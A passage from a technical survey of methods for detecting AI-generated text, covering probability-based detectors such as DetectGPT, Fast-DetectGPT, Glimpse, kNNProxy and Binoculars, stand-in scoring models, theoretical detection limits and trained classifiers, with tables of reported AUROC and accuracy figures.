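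Subtracting μ, which is the same as adding the entropy (−μ), corrects for how predictable each position is. In tests on five models and three kinds of text, entropy alone had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, and average log-probability had 0.87. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines them and divides by σ, reached 0.99. DetectGPT averaged 0.96 on the same texts but took about 22 hours on the news passages, compared with four minutes for Fast-DetectGPT, which needs only one pass of the model over each passage.

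Bao and colleagues also ran the methods on Llama 2, a 2023 open-weight model from Meta. All the AUROCs in this table come from their tests, with the source model doing the scoring:

| Source model and text | Average log-probability | Log-rank | DetectGPT | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-NeoX, news | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 13B, news | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
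| GPT-2, Wikipedia | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-NeoX, Wikipedia | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 13B, Wikipedia | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Full access to a model doesn't guarantee that its text can be detected. Even with Llama 2's exact probabilities, DetectGPT could barely distinguish the model's Wikipedia-style text from real Wikipedia text. Fast-DetectGPT did much better with the same access, so DetectGPT's failure was partly due to its method.

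Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) refine the basic score in *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* by computing it from only the least probable tokens in a passage. They argue that stock phrases, which people and models both use, dilute the evidence. Across 12 source models, this change raised the average score of machine text from 1.43 to 2.18, while the score of human text stayed near zero.

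### What each method loses without access

Every method here begins with the probability of a text that someone else supplied. Without scoring access, none of them can run on the source model. An API with scoring access but no full distribution would still support some of them:

| Method | What it needs from the source model | With scoring access but no full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | The log-probability of each token in the passage | Works |
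| Rank, log-rank, GLTR | The number of tokens more likely than the one in the passage | Fails for any token outside the listed alternatives |
| Entropy | Every probability at each position | Fails, though an estimate is possible |
| DetectGPT | The log-probability of the passage and about 100 rewrites | Works, at about 100 times the cost of scoring one passage |
| Fast-DetectGPT | The log-probability of the passage, plus μ and σ | log p(x) is available, but μ and σ need an estimate |

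If an API listed 20 alternatives at each position of a supplied text, GLTR could still identify the green words but could not separate all the yellow ones from red and purple. Fast-DetectGPT can still work well without the missing probabilities. In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues estimated μ and σ from the few probabilities that OpenAI's API did report. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, they reached an AUROC of 0.98 on text from ChatGPT, which then ran on the same family of models. They estimated only μ and σ, so outsiders can't use the method with a model that reports no log-probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra.

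### Limits that remain with full access

**Short texts.** Evidence builds up slowly. If the texts in the 20-token example were four times as long, with the same mix of choices, the machine text's score would only double, from 1.5 to 3.1. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, give a formula for the number of tokens that a detector needs if it averages a score over tokens:

n ≥ (1/ρ) × [ (z₁ × s_human + z₂ × s_machine) / (m_machine − m_human) ]²

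The m terms are the average scores per token for machine and human text, and the s terms are their standard deviations. The factor ρ, between 0 and 1, corrects for dependence between neighbouring tokens. The z terms depend on the error rates the user will accept. They are 2.33 and 0.84 for a false positive rate of 1% and an 80% chance of catching machine text. With these values, if the averages differ by 0.25, both standard deviations are 1 and ρ is 0.54, the detector needs 298 tokens. Halving the difference between the averages quadruples the number of tokens needed.

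A threshold chosen on long texts can also be wrong for short ones. Short human texts have more variable scores, so more of them exceed the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan calculate that a threshold with a 1% false positive rate at 200 tokens has a rate of 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50. This assumes that the average human score is the same at every length, but average log-probability is lower for short texts because a model has little context for the opening words and predicts them poorly. When Janga and Zhan scored human text with GPT-2, the average fell from −3.46 per token at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. A threshold set on long texts then produced few false positives on short ones but missed more machine text.

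Machine text scores above zero on average only if something, such as a low temperature or top-k sampling, makes the model favour likely tokens. In the 20-token example, a model that drew tokens exactly in proportion to their probabilities would pick them 12, 6 and 2 times on average, for a score of zero. Bao and colleagues found that machine passages typically scored around 3 and human passages around 0, so machine text sampled in exact proportion could be hard to tell from human text by this score. Common sampling settings make detection easier. Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC rose from 0.989 to 0.998 with top-p sampling at 0.96, and was above 0.999 at a temperature of 0.8.

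Published results on unadjusted sampling seem to conflict. Holtzman and colleagues found that unadjusted samples from GPT-2 were less probable than human text. Mitchell and colleagues say they also sampled without adjustment in their main tests, but their machine passages were usually more probable than the human ones. Differences in the software or the type of text might explain this. An AUROC measured with one generation method may not hold for another.

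A model's probabilities depend on all the text in its context, including instructions that are unavailable to the detector. If a student asks for an essay in the voice of a nineteenth-century sailor, the wording is likely given that request but improbable without it. Gehrmann and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 and noted that it remains even with access to the source model. A reasoning model's hidden chain of thought creates the same problem.

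Changing a few words can remove much of the evidence that a model wrote a text. Suppose someone replaces three of the likeliest tokens in the machine text from the 20-token example with the least likely one. Each swap makes that token six times less probable and lowers the text's log-probability by log 6, or 1.79. The score falls from 1.5 to −0.6, ignoring any effect on the tokens that follow.

DetectGPT held up better than this in a simulation. Mitchell and colleagues replaced five-word stretches of machine-written news with text from T5, and the AUROC stayed above 0.8 with nearly a quarter of the text replaced. But T5 filled the gaps with plausible words, and a person trying to avoid detection might lower the AUROC more with fewer changes. Better access to the model can't recover evidence that editing has removed. Text that people and models write together is harder still to detect. In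 *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a test of such text in Chinese, average log-probability was right only 52% to 55% of the time on most kinds when the false positive rate was 1%.

### The theoretical limit

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on every possible detector, including one with the source model's weights. It depends on the total variation distance between human and machine text. To compute this distance, take each possible text, find the difference between its probability under the model and its probability among human writers, add up the sizes of these differences and halve the total. The distance, TV, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For any detector,

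AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 |

Keeping false positives low requires a larger total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. The share of machine texts that a detector catches can't exceed its false positive rate plus TV, so catching 90% of them with a false positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

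The theorem doesn't establish how large the distance between human and model text is for any real model. Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that this distance shrinks as models improve, which would make detection steadily harder. There are far too many possible texts to measure the distance directly, so they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead. By this measure, text from larger versions of GPT-2 was closer to human text. This supports the assumption, but the measurement is crude and covers only one old family of models.

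*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, arguing that convergence with human text is the goal of training a language model. This describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict human writing, better than the later stages, in which developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Mitchell and colleagues make this point in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, and suggest that the distance between model and human text may not track a model's size or ability.

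Detection results can put a lower limit on the distance. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.95 is possible only if TV is at least 0.68, so DetectGPT's result for GPT-NeoX shows that the model's news writing was far from human. The AUROC of 0.84 for GPT-3 implies only that TV is at least 0.43. GPT-3's writing may have been closer to human writing, or DetectGPT may have missed more of the difference.

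Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to the conclusion that detection is impossible. The bound applies to a single text, and investigators sometimes have many from the same source, such as all the posts from one social media account. Small differences add up across texts, so the distance between two collections approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of texts needed for a given AUROC is of the order of

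(1/TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

With a distance of 0.1, the AUROC for a single text is at most 0.60. Reaching 0.99 would take about 460 texts, up to a constant factor. That figure assumes an ideal detector, which knows how probable each text is for a human writer as well as for the model, and independent texts that all come from a person or all from the model. A platform may have that many posts from a suspected bot, but a teacher usually has one essay.

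## Detecting text with a stand-in model

An investigator who can't get the source model's probabilities can download another model as a stand-in and use its probabilities. Papers also call the stand-in a surrogate or proxy. The method can work because language models learn from similar writing and assign high probabilities to many of the same phrases. Detection is usually less accurate this way, and the loss depends on the stand-in, the detector and the text.

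### The 20-token example with a stand-in

In the earlier 20-token example, the source model always had the same three choices, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the investigator's stand-in swaps the two likeliest tokens and gives them 0.3 and 0.6. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's log-probability with the average for the scoring model's own draws. That average (−17.96) and its standard deviation (2.51) stay the same, because the three probabilities are the same numbers in a different order. Only the log-probabilities of the two texts change:

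| | Machine text | Human text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, source model | −14.09 | −24.03 | 9.94 |
| Score, source model | 1.5 | −2.4 | 4.0 |
| Log-probability, stand-in | −23.10 | −24.72 | 1.62 |
| Score, stand-in | −2.0 | −2.7 | 0.6 |

(The gaps come from unrounded scores.) The machine text's score drops far more than the human text's because the machine text uses the source model's most likely token 16 times, and the stand-in gives that token half the probability that the source model does. The machine text still scores higher only because both models give the third token a low probability, and the human text uses that token five times while the machine text uses it once.

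The gap between the scores grows with the square root of the text's length. With this stand-in, the investigator would need about 750 tokens of the same mix to match the gap that the source model gives with 20.

The right threshold also depends on which model scores the texts. A threshold of 0 separates the two texts when the source model scores them, but with the stand-in both fall below 0, so the machine text goes undetected. The investigator has to set a new threshold using texts of known origin that the stand-in has scored. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it depends only on which text in each pair scores higher.

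### The measured loss

Mitchell and colleagues tested how using a stand-in affects DetectGPT by having GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J score one another's text. Detection worked best when the same model wrote and scored the text. GPT-J was the weakest stand-in of the three.

Bao and colleagues reported a similar loss for Fast-DetectGPT. Its AUROC averaged 0.99 when five open models each scored their own text, but was only 0.91 when a stand-in scored GPT-4's text. The stand-in may not account for the whole difference, because GPT-4's text may be harder to detect whichever model scores it.

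A cleaner comparison keeps the text fixed and changes the scorer. In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on news, stories and biomedical answers from five closed models. They used several scorers, including GPT-4 itself, with estimates for the probabilities that the API did not report:

| Source of the text | GPT-Neo with GPT-J (open) | Babbage | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
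| ChatGPT | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.926 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.924 | 0.895 |
| Average | 0.906 | 0.919 | 0.954 | 0.955 |

On GPT-4's text, replacing GPT-4 with the open pair lowers detection performance by 0.065. This accounts for most of the 0.09 drop from 0.99, and the remaining 0.025 could come from harder text, different genres or the estimated probabilities. Using GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same company, as the stand-in recovers more than half of the loss from replacing GPT-4.

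The other rows weaken the case that detection requires the source model. The small Babbage model detected ChatGPT's text as well as GPT-3.5, the family ChatGPT belongs to. OpenAI's two newer models were also better than the two open models at detecting text from Anthropic and Google, so part of their advantage comes from something other than being the source of the text.

The loss was larger outside English. On ChatGPT text in six other languages, including Chinese, Russian and Arabic, GPT-3.5 scored 0.977 and the open pair scored 0.886. Both open models were trained on the Pile, a collection of English-language datasets, so the larger loss may be due more to the choice of stand-in than to a limit of stand-ins in general.

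### Why a small stand-in can do better

In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found that smaller open models make better stand-ins than larger ones, even though the largest would be expected to behave most like a large closed model. They ran DetectGPT's curvature test with 23 scoring models on text from 15 source models. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.81, while GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, reached 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

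The published version, *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024), gives 0.86 and 0.62 for the same pair. The difference is smaller but points the same way. It also adds GPT-4 and, for models from the OPT family, results with plain average log-probability:

| Stand-in | Curvature, ChatGPT text | Curvature, GPT-4 text | Average log-probability, ChatGPT text | Average log-probability, GPT-4 text |
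|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| OPT-350M | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute the curvature results to how closely each model fits its training data. A large model predicts human writing well, so human text gets a high log-probability and often sits at a local peak, while text from another model, especially a smaller one, may not. When OPT-6.7B scored text from OPT-125M, the AUROC was 0.33, meaning that the human text usually looked more machine-written than the machine text. A small model predicts human writing less well and gives higher scores to text from almost any model its own size or larger.

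Training time has a similar effect. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, as detectors, and the final checkpoint was always the worst. Of the models they used, only Pythia had public checkpoints from partway through training.

The 20-token example shows how a less confident model can be a better stand-in. Suppose a second stand-in gives the two most likely tokens a probability of 0.45 each. The machine text then scores 0.7 and the human text −2.2, a gap of 3.0. The gap was 0.6 with the first stand-in, which confidently ranked the two tokens in the opposite order from the source model.

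The last two columns of the table limit this finding, however. With average log-probability, the stand-in's size made almost no difference on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and even OPT-6.7B reached 0.94. The methods probably differ because the curvature test depends on exact wording, and the probability peaks of two sharply fitted models rarely coincide, while average log-probability only measures whether a text is predictable overall. Much of the apparent disadvantage of a large stand-in therefore comes from using it with DetectGPT.

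In *Glimpse*, Bao and colleagues dispute that small models are better in general. With Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.954, while Babbage averaged 0.919. They list Babbage at 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3.5 at 175 billion, but OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's size, and the hidden size that Finlayson and colleagues estimated for it is typical of much smaller models.

Their results for open models neither rise nor fall consistently with size. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.787, Qwen2.5 7B 0.746 and Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, 0.679. The older GPT-Neo and GPT-J reached 0.906, though the comparison isn't quite even because they were used as a pair and the newer models were used alone. Still, a model that writes better text is not necessarily a better stand-in, so an investigator has to test candidates instead of choosing by size or date.

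### Glimpse

If a closed model's API reports some probabilities, an investigator can use that model as the scorer and use Glimpse to estimate the rest. The simplest version, the geometric one, makes each unlisted probability a constant fraction of the one before. In the soup example, that fraction was 0.8. With this estimated tail, the average log-probability of the model's draws after "The soup is" is −2.28. Ignoring the unlisted tokens would give −1.12, because they contribute about half of the total.

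The tail matters for detection too. When Bao and colleagues set the unlisted probabilities to zero, the average AUROC with GPT-3.5 as scorer fell from 0.963 to 0.931. The shape of the tail mattered less, since two more elaborate estimates gave nearly the same averages as the geometric one. With GPT-3.5 as scorer, the geometric estimate averaged 0.954 across the five closed models, about halfway from the open pair's 0.906 to a perfect score.

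Bao and colleagues also placed a general writing instruction before each passage they scored, as a partial substitute for the unknown prompt that produced the text. The wording of this instruction affected GPT-4's results more than those of the other scorers.

Glimpse still needs scoring access to the closed model. In *kNNProxy*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's current API no longer returns the GPT-4 probabilities that Glimpse used. They ran Glimpse with Davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, instead, and it averaged 0.930 on text from eight closed models. On text from GPT-4 Turbo it scored 0.845, slightly below the open pair's 0.854.

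### DALD and kNNProxy

Other methods use only a closed model's output, which any customer can collect. DALD, a 2024 method from Zeng and colleagues, trains a stand-in further on samples from a closed model to bring its probabilities closer to that model's. In tests by Wong and colleagues, DALD raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC on the eight closed models from 0.893 to 0.923, but on GPT-4 Turbo's text the AUROC fell from 0.854 to 0.811. DALD also used a different base model, Llama 2 7B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

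kNNProxy leaves the stand-in's weights alone and corrects its predictions with a lookup table:

1. Collect text from the source model or a similar one. Wong and colleagues used GPT-4 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.
2. Run the stand-in over this text. At each position, store its hidden state and the token that came next.
3. At each position of the suspect text, find the stored contexts that are most similar. Their next tokens form a second set of probabilities, with closer matches counting for more.
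4. Mix the two sets of probabilities: p_mixed = λ × p_stand-in + (1 − λ) × p_lookup.
5. Run an ordinary detector, such as Fast-DetectGPT, on the mixture.

λ is the weight on the stand-in's own probabilities. If the lookup in the 20-token example recovers the source model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, mixing them equally (λ = 0.5) with the first stand-in's 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. These are the same as the undecided stand-in's probabilities, so the gap rises from 0.6 to 3.0.

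Wong and colleagues chose a single example to illustrate the same kind of correction, a real question about whether health care benefits in Kenya meet the principles of universal coverage. Falcon-7B, an open model, gave the human answer an average log-probability of −2.66 and GPT-4's answer −2.71, so the human answer looked slightly more machine-written. With kNNProxy, the averages were −3.35 for the human answer and −2.99 for GPT-4's, so GPT-4's answer correctly looked more machine-written.

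Across the eight closed models, kNNProxy raised Fast-DetectGPT's average from 0.893 to 0.954, though the base model again changed as well. The stored text came only from GPT-4, but text from Claude and Gemini also became easier to detect. In a separate test, stored text from Claude worked less well than text from GPT-4, even for detecting Claude 3 Sonnet (0.916 against 0.966). The lookup table may mostly make the stand-in more like chat models in general, although the two collections of stored text could also have differed in size and quality.

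The AUROC rose from 0.879 with 10,000 stored entries to 0.943 with 6 million. Capping very low log-probabilities at −7.5 also raised it, from 0.911 to 0.943. Without the cap, a few tokens that the stand-in model predicts badly can dominate the average for a whole passage.

Wong and colleagues derive a limit on the distance between the source model's probabilities and those from the lookup:

distance ≤ L × r + V × √( log(2V/δ) / (2k) )

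The first part is the error from imperfect matches, where r is their average distance from the suspect context and L is how fast the source model's predictions change with context. The second part is the error from having few matches, where k is their effective number, V is the size of the vocabulary and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. This is why a good lookup needs matches that are both close and numerous. But the limit is too loose to guarantee anything. With a vocabulary of 50,000, 1,000 equally weighted matches and δ at 0.05, the second part alone is over 4,000, while the distance it is meant to limit can never exceed 2.

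The method can also identify, to some extent, which model wrote a text. With a separate lookup table for each of four models, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Binoculars

Binoculars compares two open models and needs nothing from the source model. It divides the perplexity of the text under one model by the cross-perplexity, which measures how poorly the second model predicts what the first would write at the same positions:

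B(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ) ) / exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v) log r(v) )

Here q and r are the two models' probabilities, i runs over positions and v over the vocabulary. An unusual topic tends to raise both numbers, so dividing one by the other partly cancels the topic's effect. A low ratio suggests machine-generated text.

The two imperfect stand-ins from the 20-token example can serve as the pair, with the undecided one supplying q and the one with the swapped tokens supplying r. The cross-perplexity is 2.72. The machine text has a perplexity of 2.40 and a ratio of 0.88, and the human text has a perplexity of 3.24 and a ratio of 1.19. The pair separates the texts even though neither model has the source model's probabilities.

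Wong and colleagues ran Binoculars with Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained further to follow instructions. Binoculars averaged 0.974 on the eight closed models, compared with 0.893 for Fast-DetectGPT, and adding kNNProxy raised its average to 0.990. On GPT-4's text, it scored 0.981 without kNNProxy. Detection from GPT-4's own probabilities, using Fast-DetectGPT and the various Glimpse estimates, had scored at most 0.972 on the same test set. A better detector with GPT-4's full distribution might score higher still, but on ordinary text two small open models made up for the missing access.

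That result doesn't hold for text that someone has tried to disguise. The DetectRL benchmark includes paraphrased and deliberately altered text from four source models. Binoculars averaged 0.833 across the four models but only 0.552 on Claude Instant. With kNNProxy, the average was 0.998, but the lookup table in that test contained training text from the benchmark.

Wong and colleagues also built the table from one source model and tested it on the other three. The average F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, was 0.906, compared with 0.737 for Binoculars alone. Claude's text was again the hardest to detect, with scores of 0.68 to 0.76. Samples from the model being detected, in the same kind of text, still matter even if the model's probabilities aren't available.

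### Closed models from 2026

*Beyond Global Scalars* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called NeuroStat on six more recent models. NeuroStat uses a single stand-in, Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. It keeps the log-probability of every token in order, so that averaging doesn't hide a short machine-written passage, and combines these with the stand-in's hidden states. It was also trained on 500 pairs of human texts and their machine-polished versions, so its results reflect more than the stand-in's probabilities.

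For the test, MOSAIC, the six models rewrote 16,000 human texts under 36 kinds of instruction intended to defeat detectors. The techniques included replacing words with synonyms, translating text through several languages, mixing human and machine sentences, and inserting invisible characters.

| Source model | Weights, according to Li and colleagues | AUROC | Machine texts caught at a 5% false positive rate |
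|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 0.796 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.813 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.827 | 57% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Closed | 0.841 | 59% |
| GLM-5.0 | Open | 0.862 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.865 | 63% |

Li and colleagues describe the gap in AUROC between open and closed models as only 3 to 7 points (0.03 to 0.07), though for MiniMax it is closer to 2. The same Qwen model scored text from all six models, so the gap can't show how much detection performance is lost by using a stand-in for closed models, which is how they present it. The detector never used GLM's or Kimi's own probabilities, even though their weights are public, so outsiders had no more access to the open models in this test than to the closed ones.

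The gap must come from the texts or from how well they suit the detector. GPT-5.4's text may be harder to distinguish from a person's, or the model may be better at following instructions to disguise it. The three highest-scoring models all come from Chinese companies, as does Qwen, so overlapping training data might also explain the ranking by making their text easier to detect with this stand-in. Six models are too few to separate these explanations. Researchers could measure the value of access by scoring Kimi's text once with Qwen and once with Kimi itself.

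NeuroStat's overall AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.771 for DetectAnyLLM, an earlier detector that also trains its stand-in on labelled pairs. The zero-shot methods Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT did no better than chance, scoring 0.486 and 0.464. Li and colleagues used Qwen2-0.5B as the reference model for all the zero-shot methods, and Binoculars might have done better with its usual pair of 7-billion-parameter models.

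Much of the difficulty comes from the disguises. On MIRAGE, another benchmark, NeuroStat scored 0.996 and DetectAnyLLM scored 0.953 on text that models had generated without instructions to disguise it. None of these tests covers the models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

### What AUROC hides at low false positive rates

A stand-in can keep a high AUROC and still be useless for making accusations. Suppose one human text in 100 scores above every machine text, and the other 99 score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold with a false positive rate under 1% misses every machine text. Those high-scoring human texts might be passages that the stand-in happens to predict well.

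A detector with a higher AUROC can also catch fewer machine texts at a given false positive rate. On the generated texts in MIRAGE, a trained detector called ImBD had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.777 for Fast-DetectGPT. At a false positive rate of 5%, however, ImBD caught 41% of machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 43%.

On MOSAIC, with 5% of human texts wrongly flagged, DetectAnyLLM detected 41% of machine texts and Binoculars 4%, so Binoculars flagged human texts slightly more often than machine ones. NeuroStat detected 51% of GPT-5.4's texts. If GPT-5.4 had written 100 of 1,000 essays and disguised them in these ways, NeuroStat would flag 51 of them along with 45 essays by people, so almost half of the essays it flagged would be human.

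Even these figures depend on a threshold that suits the text. When Bao and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for news, stories and biomedical answers, the open pair classified 92% of texts correctly. With one threshold for all three, accuracy fell to 88% overall and from 83% to 76% on the biomedical answers. An investigator who doesn't know the source model, the prompt or the genre has little basis for choosing a better threshold.

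Claims about very low false positive rates need large samples of human text. Bao and colleagues report that Babbage was the best scorer at false positive rates below 0.1%, though GPT-4 was usually better between 1% and 10%. Their combined test had only 450 human texts, so a rate below 0.1% means no false positives, and a single unusual human text could change the ranking.

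## Detectors trained on a model's output

A trained detector doesn't need probabilities from the source model. Its developers collect text known to come from a model and text known to come from people, then train a classifier to tell the two apart. They can do this for any model whose output they can get, including a closed model whose API returns only text. The detector's performance depends on the number of samples, which model wrote the model text, and the sampling settings used.

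### How a classifier learns from samples

The simplest classifiers count words. Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word is more common in the machine samples and negative if it is more common in the human ones. To score a new text, the classifier adds up the weights and turns the total into a probability:

z = b + Σ wᵢ × cᵢ

P(machine) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here cᵢ is the number of times word i appears, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Suppose b is −1 and an essay contains "crucial" once (weight 1.5), "moreover" twice (0.8 each) and "loads" once (−0.6), with a weight of zero for every other word. Then z is 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. (These weights are invented.)

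A detector trained on few samples picks up chance differences between human and machine texts. For example, a word might appear in one text in ten, whoever the author is. If the developers have ten texts of each kind, the word has about a 2.5% chance of appearing in at least three of the machine texts and none of the human ones. Among 1,000 such words, about 25 would look like signs of machine writing by luck. With thousands of samples, coincidences that large almost never happen, and small real differences become detectable.

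Many detectors start from a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, a 2019 Facebook model designed to analyse text rather than generate it. Developers fine-tune the model, or train it further, on labelled samples. The resulting detector can use word order and context as well as word counts.

### The GPT-2 experiments

OpenAI could generate as many GPT-2 samples as it liked. The simple detector it released in May 2019 counted words and pairs of words. Half the test texts were human, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On unadjusted samples, the detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. With top-k sampling at 40, the figures were 97% and 93%. Solaiman and colleagues also tried a crude use of the model's own probabilities, a threshold on the total probability that the largest GPT-2 gave to a text. On top-k samples, this was right 83% to 85%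 of the time, less often than counting words in a large set of samples.

Fine-tuning RoBERTa raised accuracy on the largest GPT-2 to about 95%. Solaiman and colleagues then trained a separate detector on each combination of four model sizes and three sampling methods, and tested every detector on all 12 kinds of text. These are the results with top-p sampling for detectors trained on the smallest and largest models:

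| Trained on | Tested on 124 million | 355 million | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 99.3% | 96.6% | 90.9% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 96.9% | 96.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |

A detector trained on the largest model's text was no less accurate on text from the smaller models, while one trained on the smallest model's text missed much of the largest model's output. This is probably because detectors trained on small models learn to rely on obvious mistakes that larger models don't make. Outsiders are therefore at a disadvantage when a developer publishes its small models and withholds the large ones, as OpenAI did for most of 2019.

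The sampling method mattered even more than size. For the largest GPT-2:

| Trained on | Tested on unadjusted samples | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k samples | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Top-p samples | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The top-k detector was almost perfect on top-k samples but no better than guessing on text the same model generated without the top-k limit. Training on top-p samples avoided this problem, probably because Solaiman and colleagues varied *p* between 0.8 and 1, so the samples covered a range of settings.

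These tests used passages of 510 tokens. Accuracy passed 90% once passages reached about 70 English words, and training the detector on passages of random length improved its accuracy on short ones. After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a detector based on the original model fell to 76%.

### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

Samples are enough only if a detector built on some other model can match one built on the source model itself. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, argued that it can't. They trained Grover, a model that writes news articles to fit a given headline, date and publication, in three sizes that matched those of GPT-2. They then turned Grover and several other models into detectors, giving each 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 real ones to learn from. Accuracy on articles by the largest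 Grover was:

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2% |

The 92% figure reflects the detector's size as well as its relation to the generator. No competing detector was as large as Grover-Mega, and the medium-sized Grover scored 12 points lower. Grover led GPT-2 by 9 points among medium-sized models and 4 among small ones. Some of that lead may come from Grover's training on news, since Zellers and colleagues adapted BERT (the Google model that RoBERTa improves on) to news but did not do the same for GPT-2.

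Their explanation for the rest is top-p sampling, which removes the least likely tokens at every step. If human writing followed the model's probabilities, a person's text of *n* tokens would have a pⁿ chance of staying within the top *p* throughout. For *p* = 0.96 and 100 tokens, that is about 1.7%. A text that always stays within the top *p* is therefore suspicious, but a detector can identify such a text only if it ranks tokens much as the generator does.

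Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping generators private would leave little defence against their misuse. Solaiman and colleagues disputed both this conclusion and the finding behind it. In their tests, a fine-tuned RoBERTa consistently beat a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size at detecting GPT-2's text. They attributed this to RoBERTa processing a passage in both directions, while GPT-2 uses only the text before each word. They also argued that releasing a model makes misuse possible too, and that no detector is impenetrable.

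The two experiments differ in the kind of text, the rival detector and probably the number of samples, so neither refutes the other. OpenAI had plenty of samples, while Zellers and colleagues limited themselves to 5,000 articles, reasoning that a platform rarely has many examples from one adversary. Shared weights may help most when samples are scarce.

The Grover experiments also indicate how much of a model's output it takes to train a detector. With only 16 to 256 articles from Grover-Mega, the detector's accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from the medium-sized Grover to the training set raised accuracy to about 78%. With more than 5,000 articles from Grover-Mega itself, accuracy reached 98%.

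### GPT-3 and its 1,604 training samples

OpenAI released far less GPT-3 text than GPT-2 text. In an undated thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-3 Detector for generated text*, a user worried about schools requested an equivalent of the GPT-2 detector and asked whether OpenAI could offer one through its API.

Fröhling and Zubiaga (2021), in *Feature-based detection of automated language models*, used text samples that OpenAI had published. After setting some aside for testing, they had 1,604 GPT-3 samples to train on, compared with 250,000 for each GPT-2 dataset. They measured features such as sentence structure, variety of vocabulary, repetition and how consistently a text keeps to its subject, then trained a small neural network on these measurements instead of the text itself. The network runs on an ordinary computer and doesn't need a language model.

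| Detector trained on | Accuracy on that model's text | Accuracy on GPT-3 | AUROC on GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 77.9% | 77.9% | 0.86 |
| Smallest GPT-2, unadjusted | 89.7% | 47.5% | 0.47 |
| Largest GPT-2, unadjusted | 75.9% | 46.8% | 0.42 |
| Smallest GPT-2, top-k | 92.7% | 53.7% | 0.77 |
| Largest GPT-2, top-k | 85.8% | 53.5% | 0.55 |
| Grover | 69.2% | 53.7% | 0.55 |

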